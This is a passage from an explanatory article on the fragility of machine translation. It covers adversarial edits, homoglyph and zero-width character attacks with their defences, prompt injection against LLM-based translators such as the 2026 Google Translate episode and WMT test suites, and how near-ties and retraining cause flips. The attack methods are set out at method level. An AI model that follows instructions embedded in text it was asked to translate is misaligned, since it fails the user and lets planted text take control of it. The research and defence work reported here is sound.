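Some of the edits were very small. Changing "100°F" to "102°F" in a cry for help made Google's German translation give the temperature as 22°C (72°F) instead of about 39°C. Another small edit changed Systran's "grau" (grey) to "froh" (happy) in a sentence about feeling grey that Hong Kong had decided to join China. Google's users had noticed a similar error in 2019.

In another attack, the researchers found a string of meaningless fragments that made Bing drop both the string and whatever came after it. It worked on 76 of 100 test inputs. In one of them, a sentence about Apple's share price ended with the string and the words "the revolution begins at 6pm", and the German translation contained only the news about Apple. A moderator who could read only the German would have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

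The program could also turn a threat into gibberish that still translated as a threat. Google translated one such string into German as "I will bomb the country". Between 11% and 17.5% of these attacks carried over to the commercial system, depending on the service.

All the published examples worked on the real services in April 2020. A provider's next update could have stopped any of them from working, though an attacker could then make a new copy.

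### Text that looks the same but has different codes

In these examples a careful reader could at least see the edit. Other attacks leave the text looking exactly as it did before.

Nearly all computers use Unicode, a standard that assigns a number to each character. The Latin letter "a" is 97, while the Cyrillic letter that looks just like it is 1072. If someone types "pay" with the Cyrillic letter, a person still sees "pay", but a translation system receives a string that may never have appeared in its training data. Specialists call these look-alike characters homoglyphs.

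Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, tested homoglyphs and three other kinds of hidden change:

- Zero-width characters take up no space on the screen. Some of them tell software where it may break a line or whether to join two letters.
- Direction codes, which exist so that Arabic or Hebrew can appear alongside English, can make the screen show letters in a different order from the stored one.
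- Deletion codes such as backspace can hide a character that is still in the stored text. They rarely survive copying and pasting, so an attacker would usually have to send them to the service directly.

The paper shows how an open English–French model translated "And I think about my father." when the sentence contained zero-width characters. The meanings in the table are approximate.

| Hidden characters | BLEU | Meaning of the French output |
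|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | And I think about my father. |
| 1 | 19.3 | I think that it's the end of the road for my father. |
| 2 | 12.4 | I think that the worry about my body fat worries him. |
| 3 | 1.9 | One person's soul must not be confused with another's. |
| 4 | 1.9 | "A parent parent parent", with "I think that" in the middle |
| 5 | 0.9 | "And" dozens of times, then fragments |

The first two errors are easy to trace. In the first, a hidden character after the "a" of "about" leaves "bout", which is also the French word for "end", and "bout" appears in the output. In the second, a hidden character splits "father" into "fat" and "her". The model evidently translated the pieces it received. With three or more hidden characters, the output has little to do with the source.

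Boucher and colleagues then attacked Google Translate and Microsoft's Azure service, translating from English into French. They used only 20 short sentences because each request cost money. Translation quality fell at both services, and fell further as the number of hidden changes grew from one to five. The paper plots the scores but doesn't give the numbers, and 20 sentences are too few for a precise estimate. Sentences altered to attack one service also worsened the other's translations.

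The attackers didn't need a copy of the model or any knowledge of how it worked. Their program began with random versions of a sentence, kept those that changed the translation most and combined them to make new ones. On the open model, the search took an average of 432 seconds per sentence. For the commercial services, they cut it to three rounds, which probably meant roughly a hundred requests per altered sentence. At Google's 2020 price, as given by Wallace and colleagues, a hundred 50-character requests would cost 10 cents.

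### Attacks compared with ordinary typing

An attacker can try many edits to a sentence and keep the one that does the most damage, whereas someone who mistypes a word makes only one. Suppose that one in a thousand possible edits reverses the meaning of the translation. A single random edit then has a 0.1% chance of doing so. If an attacker tries 1,000 random edits, the chance of finding at least one that does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and an attacker who searches intelligently will do better.

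Wallace and colleagues searched for a phrase that would ruin Systran's translation of any sentence it followed, and found that repeating one German word seven times did this. With the phrase attached, Systran's outputs scored 5.46 BLEU against its own translations of the unaltered sentences. Seven random tokens did far less damage, with scores of 62.2 and 58.8 in two trials.

A user therefore can't infer from an attack's success rate how often a stray comma will change a meaning. Good results on ordinary edits don't rule out a harmful edit either. In Jwalapuram's test, an added full stop had little effect on Google's translations from German, but the test tried one particular edit on each sentence, and other edits might have done serious harm. The attacks do show that changing one word or character is enough to damage the translation of many ordinary sentences. With a trillion words translated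 a month, some people will presumably make such a change by accident.

Hidden differences also occur without an attacker. Uzbek uses both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and software that reads scanned pages can put a letter from one into a word written in the other. *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text* (2026) classifies 359 look-alike substitutions in its test set and notes that they can pass a dictionary check. A person who pastes such text into a translation service would not know why the output was strange.

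Attacks of this kind outside the laboratory are better documented for email than for translation. *Fall of Giants* (2021), a study of zero-width characters and commercial text services, reports that in late 2018 the security firm Avanan found phishing messages that had such characters inside their web links and had got past the filters in Microsoft's Office 365.

### Cleaning the source before translation

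A service could remove many of these differences before the text reaches the model by using Unicode's standard normalization procedures, which give equivalent text the same codes. *Data interference* (2025) describes two kinds of equivalence. Under the stricter kind, two sequences should always look and behave alike, such as "é" stored as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent. The looser kind also covers characters that share an abstract meaning but look different, such as the wide "Ａ" in some Japanese text and the ordinary "A".

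However, normalization won't stop most of the attacks. A Latin "a" and a Cyrillic "а" are different letters under both definitions, so they keep their separate codes. Normalization also leaves zero-width spaces in the text.

Boucher and colleagues recommend a different treatment for each kind of change. Before translating, a service can delete zero-width characters, put text with direction codes into the order a reader sees, and apply any deletion codes. Look-alikes are harder to handle because someone has to decide which Unicode characters to replace, and with what. The researchers warn on their website, *Most Text-Based ML Systems Are Broken*, that a good defence for an English-only system may not suit a multilingual one. Persian spelling, for instance, uses a zero-width character to keep certain letters apart, so deleting it everywhere would damage correct text. Replacing every Cyrillic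 look-alike with a Latin letter would likewise corrupt Russian text.

A more general defence is to turn the source into an image and use text-recognition software to read it back, so that the model receives only what a person would see. On the open English–French model, this stopped all the attacks that used zero-width characters, direction codes or deletions, and most of those that used look-alikes. It also lowered the BLEU score on unaltered text by 6.2%, because the software sometimes misread clean sentences. This loss of quality would affect every user, although few of them will ever encounter such an attack.

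Two years later, Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023), in *When Vision Fails*, defeated this defence as well. They added small accents and other marks to letters that readers can see but easily ignore. With up to five marks per sentence, the chrF score of an open English–French model that received its input through text-recognition software fell from 60.9 to 24.2, and that of a German–English model that reads images of text directly fell from 57.9 to 24.5. Neither model was a live translation service. The researchers also asked 200 people whether 12 sentences with added marks were abusive, and for each sentence at least 80% answered correctly.

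Cleaning does nothing against the attacks found on copied models, since those use ordinary words and numbers. Wallace and colleagues proposed making the service harder to copy. For each request, the service would generate 100 alternative translations and might return one that was nearly as good as its first choice but misleading as training data. In a trial on their own model, the transfer rate for gibberish attacks fell from 38% to between 27% and 32.5%, depending on the setting. At one setting, the model's translations worsened by 0.8 BLEU points and the copy's by 1.8. The method also needs much more computation per translation.

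Wallace and colleagues told Google, Bing and Systran about the weaknesses and sent them the proposed defence, but report no reply. Boucher and colleagues also followed the usual procedure for disclosing a security fault. In *All posts by Nicholas Boucher*, Boucher introduces a later paper about which companies fixed the problem quickly, reluctantly or not at all, but he doesn't say what any translation provider did.

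### A test from 2025

The attacks on Google, Microsoft and Systran predate the move to large language models, which may also treat part of a source text as an instruction. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) reports newer attacks on Google Translate and two Chinese services, Baidu and Ali. It covers translation from English into Chinese and French, and the attacker again sees only the finished translation.

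The attack's largest reductions across the experiments were 64% in BLEU and 62% in chrF. A 64% reduction would take a service from 40 BLEU to about 14. The paper doesn't say which service these figures came from, so we can't tell from them whether Google had become easier or harder to attack since 2020. The best score for similarity in meaning was 0.881, which suggests that the edits changed the meaning of some sentences. Where the meaning changed, even a perfect translation of the altered sentence would have lost points against the original reference translation.

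## When a large language model does the translating

A neural model trained only on parallel text may translate badly, but translation is the only task it has learnt, so it turns a question in one language into a question in another. A large language model may answer the question instead, because answers often follow questions in its training text and developers usually train it further to carry out instructions.

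A large language model receives the instruction to translate and the source text as one series of tokens, called a prompt. The prompt might be "Translate the following text into French:" followed by the user's sentence. Labels or quotation marks can show where the source begins, but they are tokens too, and the model may still treat the words after them as instructions. If the source is a question or a request, the model may answer it instead of translating it. Deliberately exploiting this weakness is called prompt injection.

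### Google Translate in February 2026

When Google announced Gemini text translation in December 2025, Yao cited idioms such as "stealing my thunder" as an example of what it would translate better. Two months later, a Tumblr user called Argumate posted screenshots of an unexpected side effect. The source text was a question in Chinese with an added request in English to answer it. Google Translate translated the question and then answered it instead of repeating the request. Phonandroid's *Google Traduction se met curieusement à discuter avec les utilisateurs* reports that an X user posted a similar screenshot on 6 February 2026.

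The next day, *Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model behaviors behind task-specific fine-tuning* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated Argumate's tests on a Windows computer. All but one gave the same result. The effect appeared when the service translated from Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic or French into English, but not from English into other languages. It translated the added request normally if the request was in French, German or Japanese.

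Rewording the English request or changing its layout also stopped the effect. One of the questions got an answer only about half the time. A commenter found that changing the spacing could change the answer to a question about Christianity from yes to no.

The request may have worked only in English because English was also the output language. A sentence already in the output language needs no translation, so the model might more easily treat it as an instruction. But this doesn't explain why a reworded English request failed.

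Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026) reported on 9 February that the chatting occurred only in Advanced mode, and that switching to Classic avoided it. Android Central's *Google Translate’s latest upgrade surprised everyone by turning into a chatbot* added that it mostly affected certain languages, such as Chinese and Japanese.

Several commenters on the LessWrong post could not reproduce its results. One succeeded only with automatic language detection switched on, though the post's writer recalled not needing it. Another got an answer in desktop Firefox, but not when the browser was set to identify as a phone browser. A third got no answers and suspected that the service was using an older system, because it translated "large language model" into French and back as "tall language model".

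Google serving different models to different people is a likelier cause of these failures than chance alone. If a request works half the time, someone who tries it five times has only a 3% chance of failing every time.

The system's answers are poor evidence of which model was running. The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words* reported that the system's output named the model as Gemini 1.5 Pro, but warned that such claims are unreliable and that the actual model is not public. When asked about its hair colour, the service returned a sentence with a blank where the colour should be. The model seems to have been completing a familiar pattern rather than drawing on facts about itself.

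Google had not commented when Android Authority and Phonandroid published their reports, and no later statement or fix is known. On 26 February Google added features to Translate that explain translations and give users more control. Slator's *Google Updates Translate with AI-Powered Context and Interactive Features* (2026) described the result as "a more assistant-like experience". Google may have changed the underlying model since then without announcing it, so it is unclear whether the behaviour continues.

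### How often models answer instead of translating

The screenshots show that a language model can answer a question it should translate, but not how often it does. In *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024) measured this by giving several families of models, including GPT-3 and Llama 2, 817 factual questions to translate and counting how many outputs ended in a question mark.

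This simple check worked better than BLEU. For a question about which movies Australia still bans for being offensive, BLEU gave a good translation a score of 23 but gave the answer "No movies are banned in Australia for being offensive" a 39, because the answer shared longer runs of words with the reference.

Some outputs lost the question mark even when the source contained only the question. From Russian into English, 90.3% of outputs ended in a question mark, compared with 70.8% from English into Russian. Some of the outputs without one were irrelevant text rather than answers. Sun and Miceli-Barone suggest that English questions distract the models more because the models have seen more English than any other language.

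When the researchers then added a sentence telling the model to answer instead of translating, the share of outputs ending in a question mark fell to 62.9% from German into English and 48.6% from English into German. Larger models were sometimes more easily diverted. With GPT-3 and its instruction-trained versions, translation from English into German and French was disrupted least in mid-sized models and far more in larger ones.

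Later that year, the same researchers tested a wider range of systems at WMT, an annual conference where companies and research groups compare their translation systems (Miceli-Barone and Sun, 2024, *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*). They gave the systems plain questions and five kinds of misleading source text. The simplest kind added a direct instruction to answer the question. The other four imitated a finished translation followed by a new task. These were written in ordinary text or in JSON, a format programs use to exchange data, with or without a worked example.

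The test covered nine general language models, 11 language models specialised for translation, 16 systems of other or unknown design and four commercial online services that WMT kept anonymous. Each general model received four example translations. A version of GPT-4 judged whether each output was a translation, an answer or something else. The table compares plain questions with the direct instruction, averaged over all language pairs.

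| Type of system | Judged an answer, plain question | Judged an answer, with instruction | Ends in a question mark, plain question | Ends in a question mark, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General language models | 6% | 46% | 98% | 62% |
| Specialised language models | 6% | 26% | 98% | 95% |
| Other systems | 6% | 22% | 78% | 72% |
| Online services | 7% | 14% | 100% | 94% |

The instruction affected general language models most on both measures. The judge probably counted too many answers from the specialised models, since nearly all their outputs still ended in a question mark. Its labels are even less reliable for sources that contain a worked example. One online service scored 82.9 BLEU on those sources from English into Russian, so it must have translated most of the text closely, yet the judge labelled 78% of its outputs as answers. The judge may have mislabelled them because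 a correct translation of the worked example contains an answer. Miceli-Barone and Sun acknowledge that the judge makes mistakes, and they had no budget for human checking.

The averages also hide large differences between languages. With the direct instruction, the judge labelled 79% of GPT-4's English-to-Russian outputs as answers, but only 20% of its English-to-German outputs. For Claude 3, the figures were 100% for Russian and 97% for German.

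Systems that translated plain questions well also tended to resist the instructions, but translation quality explained only about 14% of the variation between systems. Specialised training seems to help more. The online services did best, but some may still have used older neural models in 2024, so their results are weak evidence about services that have since adopted language models.

Newer models need new tests, and no later failure rates comparable to the 2024 results appear to be public. WMT lets test suite makers specify the prompt in its 2026 campaign, so they could test the same source text under different translation instructions (WMT, 2026).

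*Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) found a related failure without any attempt to mislead the model. Users' instructions asked for translations that suited a particular audience and purpose. These instructions generally improved the translations, but they caused problems for the smallest model, which had 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). Its rate of critical failures was 2.4–7.5% without instructions and 4.8–45.5% with them, depending on the language.

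Most of these failures were outputs in the wrong language, such as Indonesian instead of Javanese, but sometimes the model answered a question instead of translating it. The models with 12 and 27 billion parameters failed less than 0.6% of the time with or without instructions. A free service as heavily used as Google Translate has a strong financial reason to use a small model, though Google hasn't disclosed its model's size.

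### Typing errors and formatting

Language models clearly outperform many older systems when the source contains typing errors. In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, Peters and Martins (2024) added four kinds of error to between 10% and 100% of the words in a test set. They fitted a straight line to the fall in COMET scores to calculate how many points each model would lose if every word contained an error.

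The table gives the results for translation from English into French. OPUS models are comparatively small, and each translates a single language pair. NLLB is a much larger model trained on parallel text in 202 languages. Tower and GPT-3.5 are large language models.

| Test | OPUS | NLLB | Tower | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET score without errors | 87.7 | 88.1 | 88.8 | 88.8 |
| Points lost: two neighbouring letters swapped | 71.0 | 21.8 | 18.7 | 4.5 |
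| Points lost: a letter missing | 64.3 | 21.6 | 18.6 | 7.3 |
| Points lost: a letter doubled | 47.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Points lost: a neighbouring key pressed | 73.4 | 25.1 | 27.1 | 8.2 |

The four models translated clean text almost equally well. But when two letters are swapped in one word in ten, the fitted line predicts a loss of about 7 points for OPUS and less than half a point for GPT-3.5.

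NLLB isn't a general language model, yet it roughly matched Tower. From French into English, swapped letters lowered its score by 20.8 points and Tower's by 27.6. Size and the number of languages don't fully explain the results either. M2M, a multilingual model about as large as a smaller version of NLLB, lost nearly as much as OPUS when letters were swapped, while the smaller NLLB did almost as well as the full-size one.

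A more robust model's remaining errors are no easier to notice. As Peters and Martins swapped more letters in French sentences, the English translations from NLLB and GPT-3.5 got worse but stayed fluent.

Typing errors still reduce the accuracy of newer language models. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tested several families of models on five language tasks and found that performance fell in all the models, including the largest. At an error rate of 10%, Qwen models did almost as well as before at judging whether one sentence follows from another, but their performance fell more on mathematical problems. Translation requires more than the gist of a sentence, so good results on the first task may not carry over to it.

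Formatting can cause much larger failures. In their English-to-Russian tests, Miceli-Barone and Sun presented one misleading source both as ordinary text and as JSON. GPT-4 wrote in Russian every time for ordinary text, but only 8.6% of the time for JSON. Llama 3 still wrote in Russian 97.8% of the time for JSON, almost unchanged. Among the online services, one fell from 100% to 63.5% and another only to 97.6%. The effect of JSON in these tests therefore depended more on the particular system than on whether it was a general language model.

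There is less evidence on punctuation. Language models had mixed results in the small English–Marathi test of missing commas, and the two chatbots Davis tested fixed some of the older services' errors but still failed on other simple sentences. Repeating Jwalapuram's full-stop test on the language models that Google and DeepL now use would give a more direct comparison.

### The wording of the translation request

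The wording of the instruction to translate can also affect the output. Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, using six models and 500 passages for each of three language pairs. They kept the source text unchanged and added spelling mistakes, learners' phrasing and casual wording to four prompts that systems had used at WMT in 2024.

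Of the realistic errors in the prompt, spelling mistakes lowered translation quality the most, while simplified or unusual phrasing had little effect. Replacing random characters did more damage than any of these. With those replacements, the correlation between translation quality and the prompt's similarity to its original ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 depending on the prompt, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Short prompts were less affected, and in one of them, realistic spelling mistakes showed no correlation with quality.

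The choice among the four correctly written prompts usually mattered more than the mistakes. The best prompt for one model could be the worst for another. One prompt gave the best results with two models but made Gemini write in the wrong language more often. Another used rows of "#" signs as separators, which seemed to help OpenAI's model, but the other models tended to copy parts of the prompt into their output.

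Mistakes in the prompt mainly made models add unwanted text or use the wrong language, and did much less harm to the models' ability to translate. This is encouraging for people who use imperfect English to ask a chatbot for a translation.

On an ordinary translation service, the provider writes the request to the model, and the user never sees it. The provider could therefore change its translations by rewording the request, even if the model and the user's source text stayed the same.

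### Different outputs for the same source

A language model's output can also vary when the source text and the request stay the same. This is mainly because of the temperature setting, which controls how much chance affects the choice of tokens.

If the model gives token i a score yᵢ, and there are N possible tokens, the probability of choosing token i at temperature T is:

pᵢ = e^(yᵢ/T) / (e^(y₁/T) + … + e^(y_N/T))

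Suppose only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2.0 and 1.8. The system chooses the first token 55% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 88% of the time at 0.1. At 0, the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the top-scoring token instead. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) notes that, in theory, the same prompt should then always give the same output.

A large language model can give different outputs for the same input because computers round numbers. On an ordinary computer, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) describes how these tiny differences can grow inside a model until it picks a different token.

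Rounding makes the result depend on the order of the calculations. A busy server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of a batch can change that order. *GYROval* (2026) describes an experiment by the company Thinking Machines Lab, which ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 on a large open model and got 80 different outputs. With software whose calculations did not depend on the batch, all 1,000 outputs were identical. A translation could therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at that moment.

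*M-GATE* (2026), a test of language models that includes translation, explains that the variation remaining at temperature 0 affects only the few cases where two options are almost equally likely. One different choice can then change the rest of the output.

A low temperature makes outputs more repeatable, but it doesn't make a model less sensitive to the source. Suppose a model makes a single choice between the correct "Le locataire n'a pas payé", with a probability of 51%, and "Le locataire a payé", with 49%, and that adding a full stop to the English reverses the two figures. At temperature 0, the output is always right without the full stop and always wrong with it. At temperature 1, the output is wrong about half the time with or without the full stop.

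Someone testing the effect of a full stop should therefore translate both versions many times. If the tenant has paid in 10 of 20 outputs without the full stop and 11 of 20 with it, the difference may well be chance, but if the counts are 0 and 20, chance is not a plausible cause. Alternating between the two versions also reduces the risk of mistaking a change of model halfway through the test for an effect of the full stop.

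*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) made this kind of comparison on general prompts rather than translations. It divided the number of different outputs by the number of runs, so even perfectly stable runs score above zero. At temperature 0, GPT-4o mini scored 0.24 when the prompt stayed the same and 0.57 when the researchers altered it slightly. A small Llama model scored 0.09 and 0.27 respectively. At temperature 0.7, almost every run gave a new answer, so comparing single outputs would have revealed little about the effect of changing the prompt.

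## Why small changes flip a translation and why retraining moves the flips

A translation system usually has more than one plausible rendering of a sentence. When the best two are almost equally probable, a tiny change to the source can change which one the system picks. Training a new model can do the same, so an update may remove some flips and create others.

### Two French verbs and a full stop

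Take two possible renderings, A and B, of a source x. In natural logarithms, the gap between them is:

d = log P(A | x) − log P(B | x)

The system outputs A if d is positive and B if d is negative. A surface change shifts d. If d crosses zero, the system switches to the other rendering, and the result is a flip if A and B differ in meaning.

A small change in d could explain the flip in Davis's sentence about the electrician whom we called to fix the telephone. French uses "travaille" for a person who works and "fonctionne" for a machine. In an invented example, "travaille" has a probability of 0.46 and "fonctionne" 0.42 when the full stop is present, so d is 0.09. Removing the stop lowers d by 0.15, to −0.06. The probabilities are now about 0.43 and 0.45, so the translation switches to "fonctionne", although neither probability has moved by more than four percentage points.

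In the shorter sentence "The electrician works on Sundays", the probabilities might be 0.90 and 0.02. Then d is 3.81, and the same shift would lower it to 3.66, so the verb would stay correct.

When two candidates for an early word are almost equally probable, a small change in the source can alter much of the translation. "The staff are happy with the new manager" could become "Le personnel est satisfait du nouveau directeur" or "Les employés sont satisfaits du nouveau directeur". Suppose "Le" has a probability of 0.48 as the first word and "Les" has 0.47. A system that always takes the most probable word starts with "Le", and the singular noun, verb and adjective follow. If a comma reverses the two probabilities, four of the seven words change but the meaning doesn't. The meaning can change too. If the near-tie is between "n'" and "a" after "Le locataire", the choice can determine whether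 the translation is "Le locataire n'a pas payé" ("The tenant has not paid") or "Le locataire a payé" ("The tenant has paid").

Beam search compares whole outputs, so many small shifts in token probabilities can add up. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026), a study of text classifiers, gives a limit that applies to any two fixed outputs. If each output has at most L tokens, and a disturbance changes each token's log-probability by at most ε, then d, the difference between the two outputs' log-probabilities, can change by at most 2Lε. For 20 tokens and an ε of 0.01, the limit is 0.4, so an output 1.5 times as probable as the other would remain more probable.

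How often choices change depends on the number of near-ties and the size of the disturbance. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) derives a formula for models whose numbers have been stored less precisely to save memory. It assumes that this adds an independent, normally distributed error to every token's score. If σ is the standard deviation of those errors and ρ(0) is the density of gaps close to zero, then for small σ:

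share of choices that change ≈ ρ(0) × σ / √π

Suppose σ is 0.1 and 5% of the gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that ρ(0) is 0.05. About 0.28% of choices would then change. If the steps were independent, a 30-token output would have about an 8% chance of at least one change. Changed sentences can therefore be fairly common even when almost every word stays the same.

However, if a model has learnt to associate a missing full stop with headlines, as Jwalapuram suspected, then removing the stop, unlike making a random error, will push many sentences in the same direction, perhaps a long way.

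### Tests that change only the rounding

Testing this account directly requires access to the probabilities. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran open language models twice on the same prompts and hardware, always choosing the most probable token. They changed only the number format between runs, from one 16-bit format to another that rounds differently.

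TinyLlama, a small model, gave different outputs for 59 of 100 maths problems. Where the outputs first differed, the median gap between the top two tokens was about 0.00001, and in 30 cases the two tokens tied exactly in one of the formats. For comparable prompts whose outputs agreed, the median gap was about 5.9.

The researchers then recalculated the model's final scoring step more precisely, but only where the gap was below 0.001, around 1% of steps. On one type of graphics processor, this raised the share of identical outputs by 22 to 36 percentage points for the models it helped most, so near-ties helped cause many of the differences. The recalculation stopped helping when the computer handled eight or more requests at once, because errors from earlier in the network then dominated.

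After the first different token, the two runs continue different texts, so they can diverge further without any more rounding error. In 24 of TinyLlama's 59 cases, the two outputs had different lengths. But different wording doesn't always change the result. On a programming test, only 26.2% of one Qwen model's outputs were identical in both formats, yet 97.6% of the programs had the same test outcome. On maths problems, though, 19% of the same model's answers switched between right and wrong.

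A near-tie is more likely to occur in a longer output. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) tested a way of speeding up language models by checking four tokens at a time, which alters the rounding. Of 150 outputs, 32% had changed by the 64th token and 60% by the 128th. Neither study tested translation, but translation models choose tokens the same way.

### One-word edits to German sentences

In *The Unreasonable Volatility of Neural Machine Translation Models*, Fadaee and Monz (2020) used "volatility" to mean large or harmful changes in a translation after a trivial edit. They trained two kinds of model on public German and English text: an older recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word, and a Transformer, the design behind most current systems.

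One of their examples adds "sehr" (very) to a German sentence that means "I am relieved and humble".

| German source | Transformer's output |
|---|---|
| Ich bin erleichtert und bescheiden. | I am easier and modest. |
| Ich bin erleichtert und sehr bescheiden. | I am relieved and very modest. |
| Ich bin sehr erleichtert und bescheiden. | I am very much easier and modest. |
| Ich bin sehr erleichtert und sehr bescheiden. | I am very easy and very modest. |

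The model translated "erleichtert" as "relieved" in only one of the four versions. The word comes from a verb that can mean "to make easier", which probably explains the competing translation.

Fadaee and Monz generated 10,000 variants by deleting or inserting common words, changing numbers by up to five, or changing a person's gender. They called a difference between translations major if it involved more than 10 token edits and stretched over more than 10 tokens. Major differences occurred in 18% of cases for the recurrent network and 13% for the Transformer. People who compared 400 randomly selected pairs judged that the edit had changed translation quality in 26% and 19% of cases, respectively.

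In one pair, the first translation correctly described an accident involving a coach with 43 senior citizens on board. When the number in the source changed to 45, the translation mentioned "a 45-year-old coach as a passenger".

These edits change the meaning of the source, so the errors are not strictly flips, and some edits improved the translation. Fadaee and Monz suspect that the models have not learnt to build the meaning of a sentence from its parts. They report no probabilities, so near-ties are only a likely explanation here. Both explanations could be true, since a model that handled German better would presumably give "relieved" a larger lead.

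Misleading word associations can also shrink the correct word's lead or put the wrong word ahead. Emelin, Titov and Sennrich (2020), in *Detecting Word Sense Disambiguation Biases in Machine Translation for Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attacks*, predicted which ambiguous words a model would get wrong from the words that occurred together in its training data. In the same way, "telephone" near "works" could favour "fonctionne" as the translation of "works". Emelin and colleagues also found that different models trained on the same data failed on different edits, so the data alone doesn't determine which edits cause errors.

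### What retraining does to near-ties

A neural network starts training with random numbers, and training adjusts them. A new model that starts from different numbers or learns from different data will have a slightly different d for every sentence. The table gives invented values of d for three sentences, each with and without its full stop. A positive d means the model chooses the correct word.

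| Sentence | Old model, with stop | Old model, without | New model, with stop | New model, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | −0.06 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.04 | −0.06 |

The update removes the flip in sentence 1 and creates one in sentence 2. Sentence 3 never flips, but its translation changes from correct to incorrect after the update, with or without the full stop.

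Google's translations of the electrician sentence fit this pattern. Google got the sentence wrong in August 2018, and by March 2019 it got it right with the full stop and wrong without it. A new model that raised d slightly could have pushed it above zero for the version with the full stop but not for the version without it.

An update can cause many regressions and still raise average accuracy. Suppose a service translates 800 of 1,000 sentences correctly, and an update fixes 60 translations and breaks 40. Accuracy rises from 80% to 82%, but if each sentence came from a different user, 40 users would see a regression.

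Hsu, Currey and colleagues trained the same kind of model twice on the same data to find out how much the random start alone matters (*Pseudo-Label Training and Model Inertia in Neural Machine Translation*, 2023). They worked at Amazon Web Services but used public data and experimental models. Two professional annotators scored the translations, and the researchers counted a sentence as worse only if both agreed.

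| Translation from English into | Identical outputs | Judged worse | Identical, with pseudo-labels | Judged worse, with pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 14.2% | 18.0% | 27.9% | 7.4% |
| Russian | 7.4% | 16.1% | 14.3% | 10.2% |
| Japanese | 2.1% | 14.9% | 5.6% | 15.0% |

The second and third columns describe ordinary training. Neither model was an improvement on the other, so the researchers compared them in both orders and averaged the results. The 18.0% for German therefore implies that one model or the other was clearly better on about 36% of sentences. "Worse" includes poor translations that became poorer, not only correct ones that became wrong.

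A second test comes closer to that standard. It used sentences whose context reveals a person's gender, such as a doctor's, and a program checked the gender in the translation. Between the two models, 5.2% of the German translations and 5.4% of the Russian ones went from right to wrong. To someone who sees only the translations, DeepL's lasting error on "My neighbor is a woman" would look much like one of these changes.

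Doubling the training data hardly helped. The share of identical German outputs rose only to 15.6%, and the share judged worse stayed at about 18%.

### Regressions in newer language models

Real updates also change the data and the training method. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of open language models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. In the five updates between similar versions, average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points, but each update also turned some correct answers into wrong ones. For example, one Qwen version correctly chose the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor chose the howler monkey. On one set of programming problems, each update broke 17 to 40 solutions that had worked.

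If near-ties cause regressions, regressions should be more common where the old model was unsure. Sheng and Lu measured how often a randomly chosen regression had lower confidence under the old model than a randomly chosen answer that stayed right. A value of 0.5 means confidence doesn't help predict regressions, and 1 means it predicts them perfectly. On a large multiple-choice test, the values ranged from 0.74 to 0.84, which fits the near-tie account. They were lower on a small programming test (0.44 to 0.64) and on harder maths (0.55 to 0.70).

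Near-ties may explain regressions less well in long outputs, where the results were weaker, though the measure may be partly responsible. For long outputs, the measure averages the probability over every token, so a near-tie at one decisive word can barely change the average when hundreds of other tokens have high probabilities. The programming test was also small, with only 10 to 17 regressions per update. The study did not test translation, and a translated sentence falls somewhere between a multiple-choice answer and a program.

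Image classifiers show a similar effect. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) explains that when a model learns new classes, smaller gaps between the scores for different classes make it more likely to misclassify images it previously got right. The paper's method is meant to preserve the old gaps.

### Training on a model's own translations

Hsu and colleagues trained one translation model, used it to translate the source side of the training data, and added these machine translations ("pseudo-labels") to the human ones. The output of models trained on the mixture changed less after retraining and in response to small errors in the source. The researchers use the term "model inertia" to cover both kinds of stability.

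They suggest that the method works because it simplifies the data. Human translators may render the same sentence in several ways, while a model's translations are more uniform. This would fit the near-tie explanation, because more uniform examples should give the usual rendering a bigger lead. But the study measured how varied the word translations were, not the gaps between competing outputs.

Stability after retraining does not always go with stability after a typing error. The next table averages results for translation from English into German, Russian and Japanese. The first two columns of figures show how similar the outputs are to each other, where 100 means identical. The last column shows the change in an automatic quality score after about one word in ten was misspelled, so a figure closer to zero is better.

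| Training method | Similarity after retraining | Similarity after misspellings | Change in quality after misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2 | 65.8 | −0.81 |
| Pseudo-labels | 74.1 | 70.4 | −0.87 |
| Back-translation | 65.4 | 64.8 | −0.93 |
| Random word splitting | 61.7 | 71.9 | −0.55 |

Back-translation creates extra training pairs by translating text from the target language back into the source language. Random word splitting, which varies how words break into tokens during training, protected best against misspellings but did not improve stability after retraining. Pseudo-labels made the outputs more alike without reducing the loss of quality, so a company that measured only consistency would overestimate the benefit.

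### Training on text with errors

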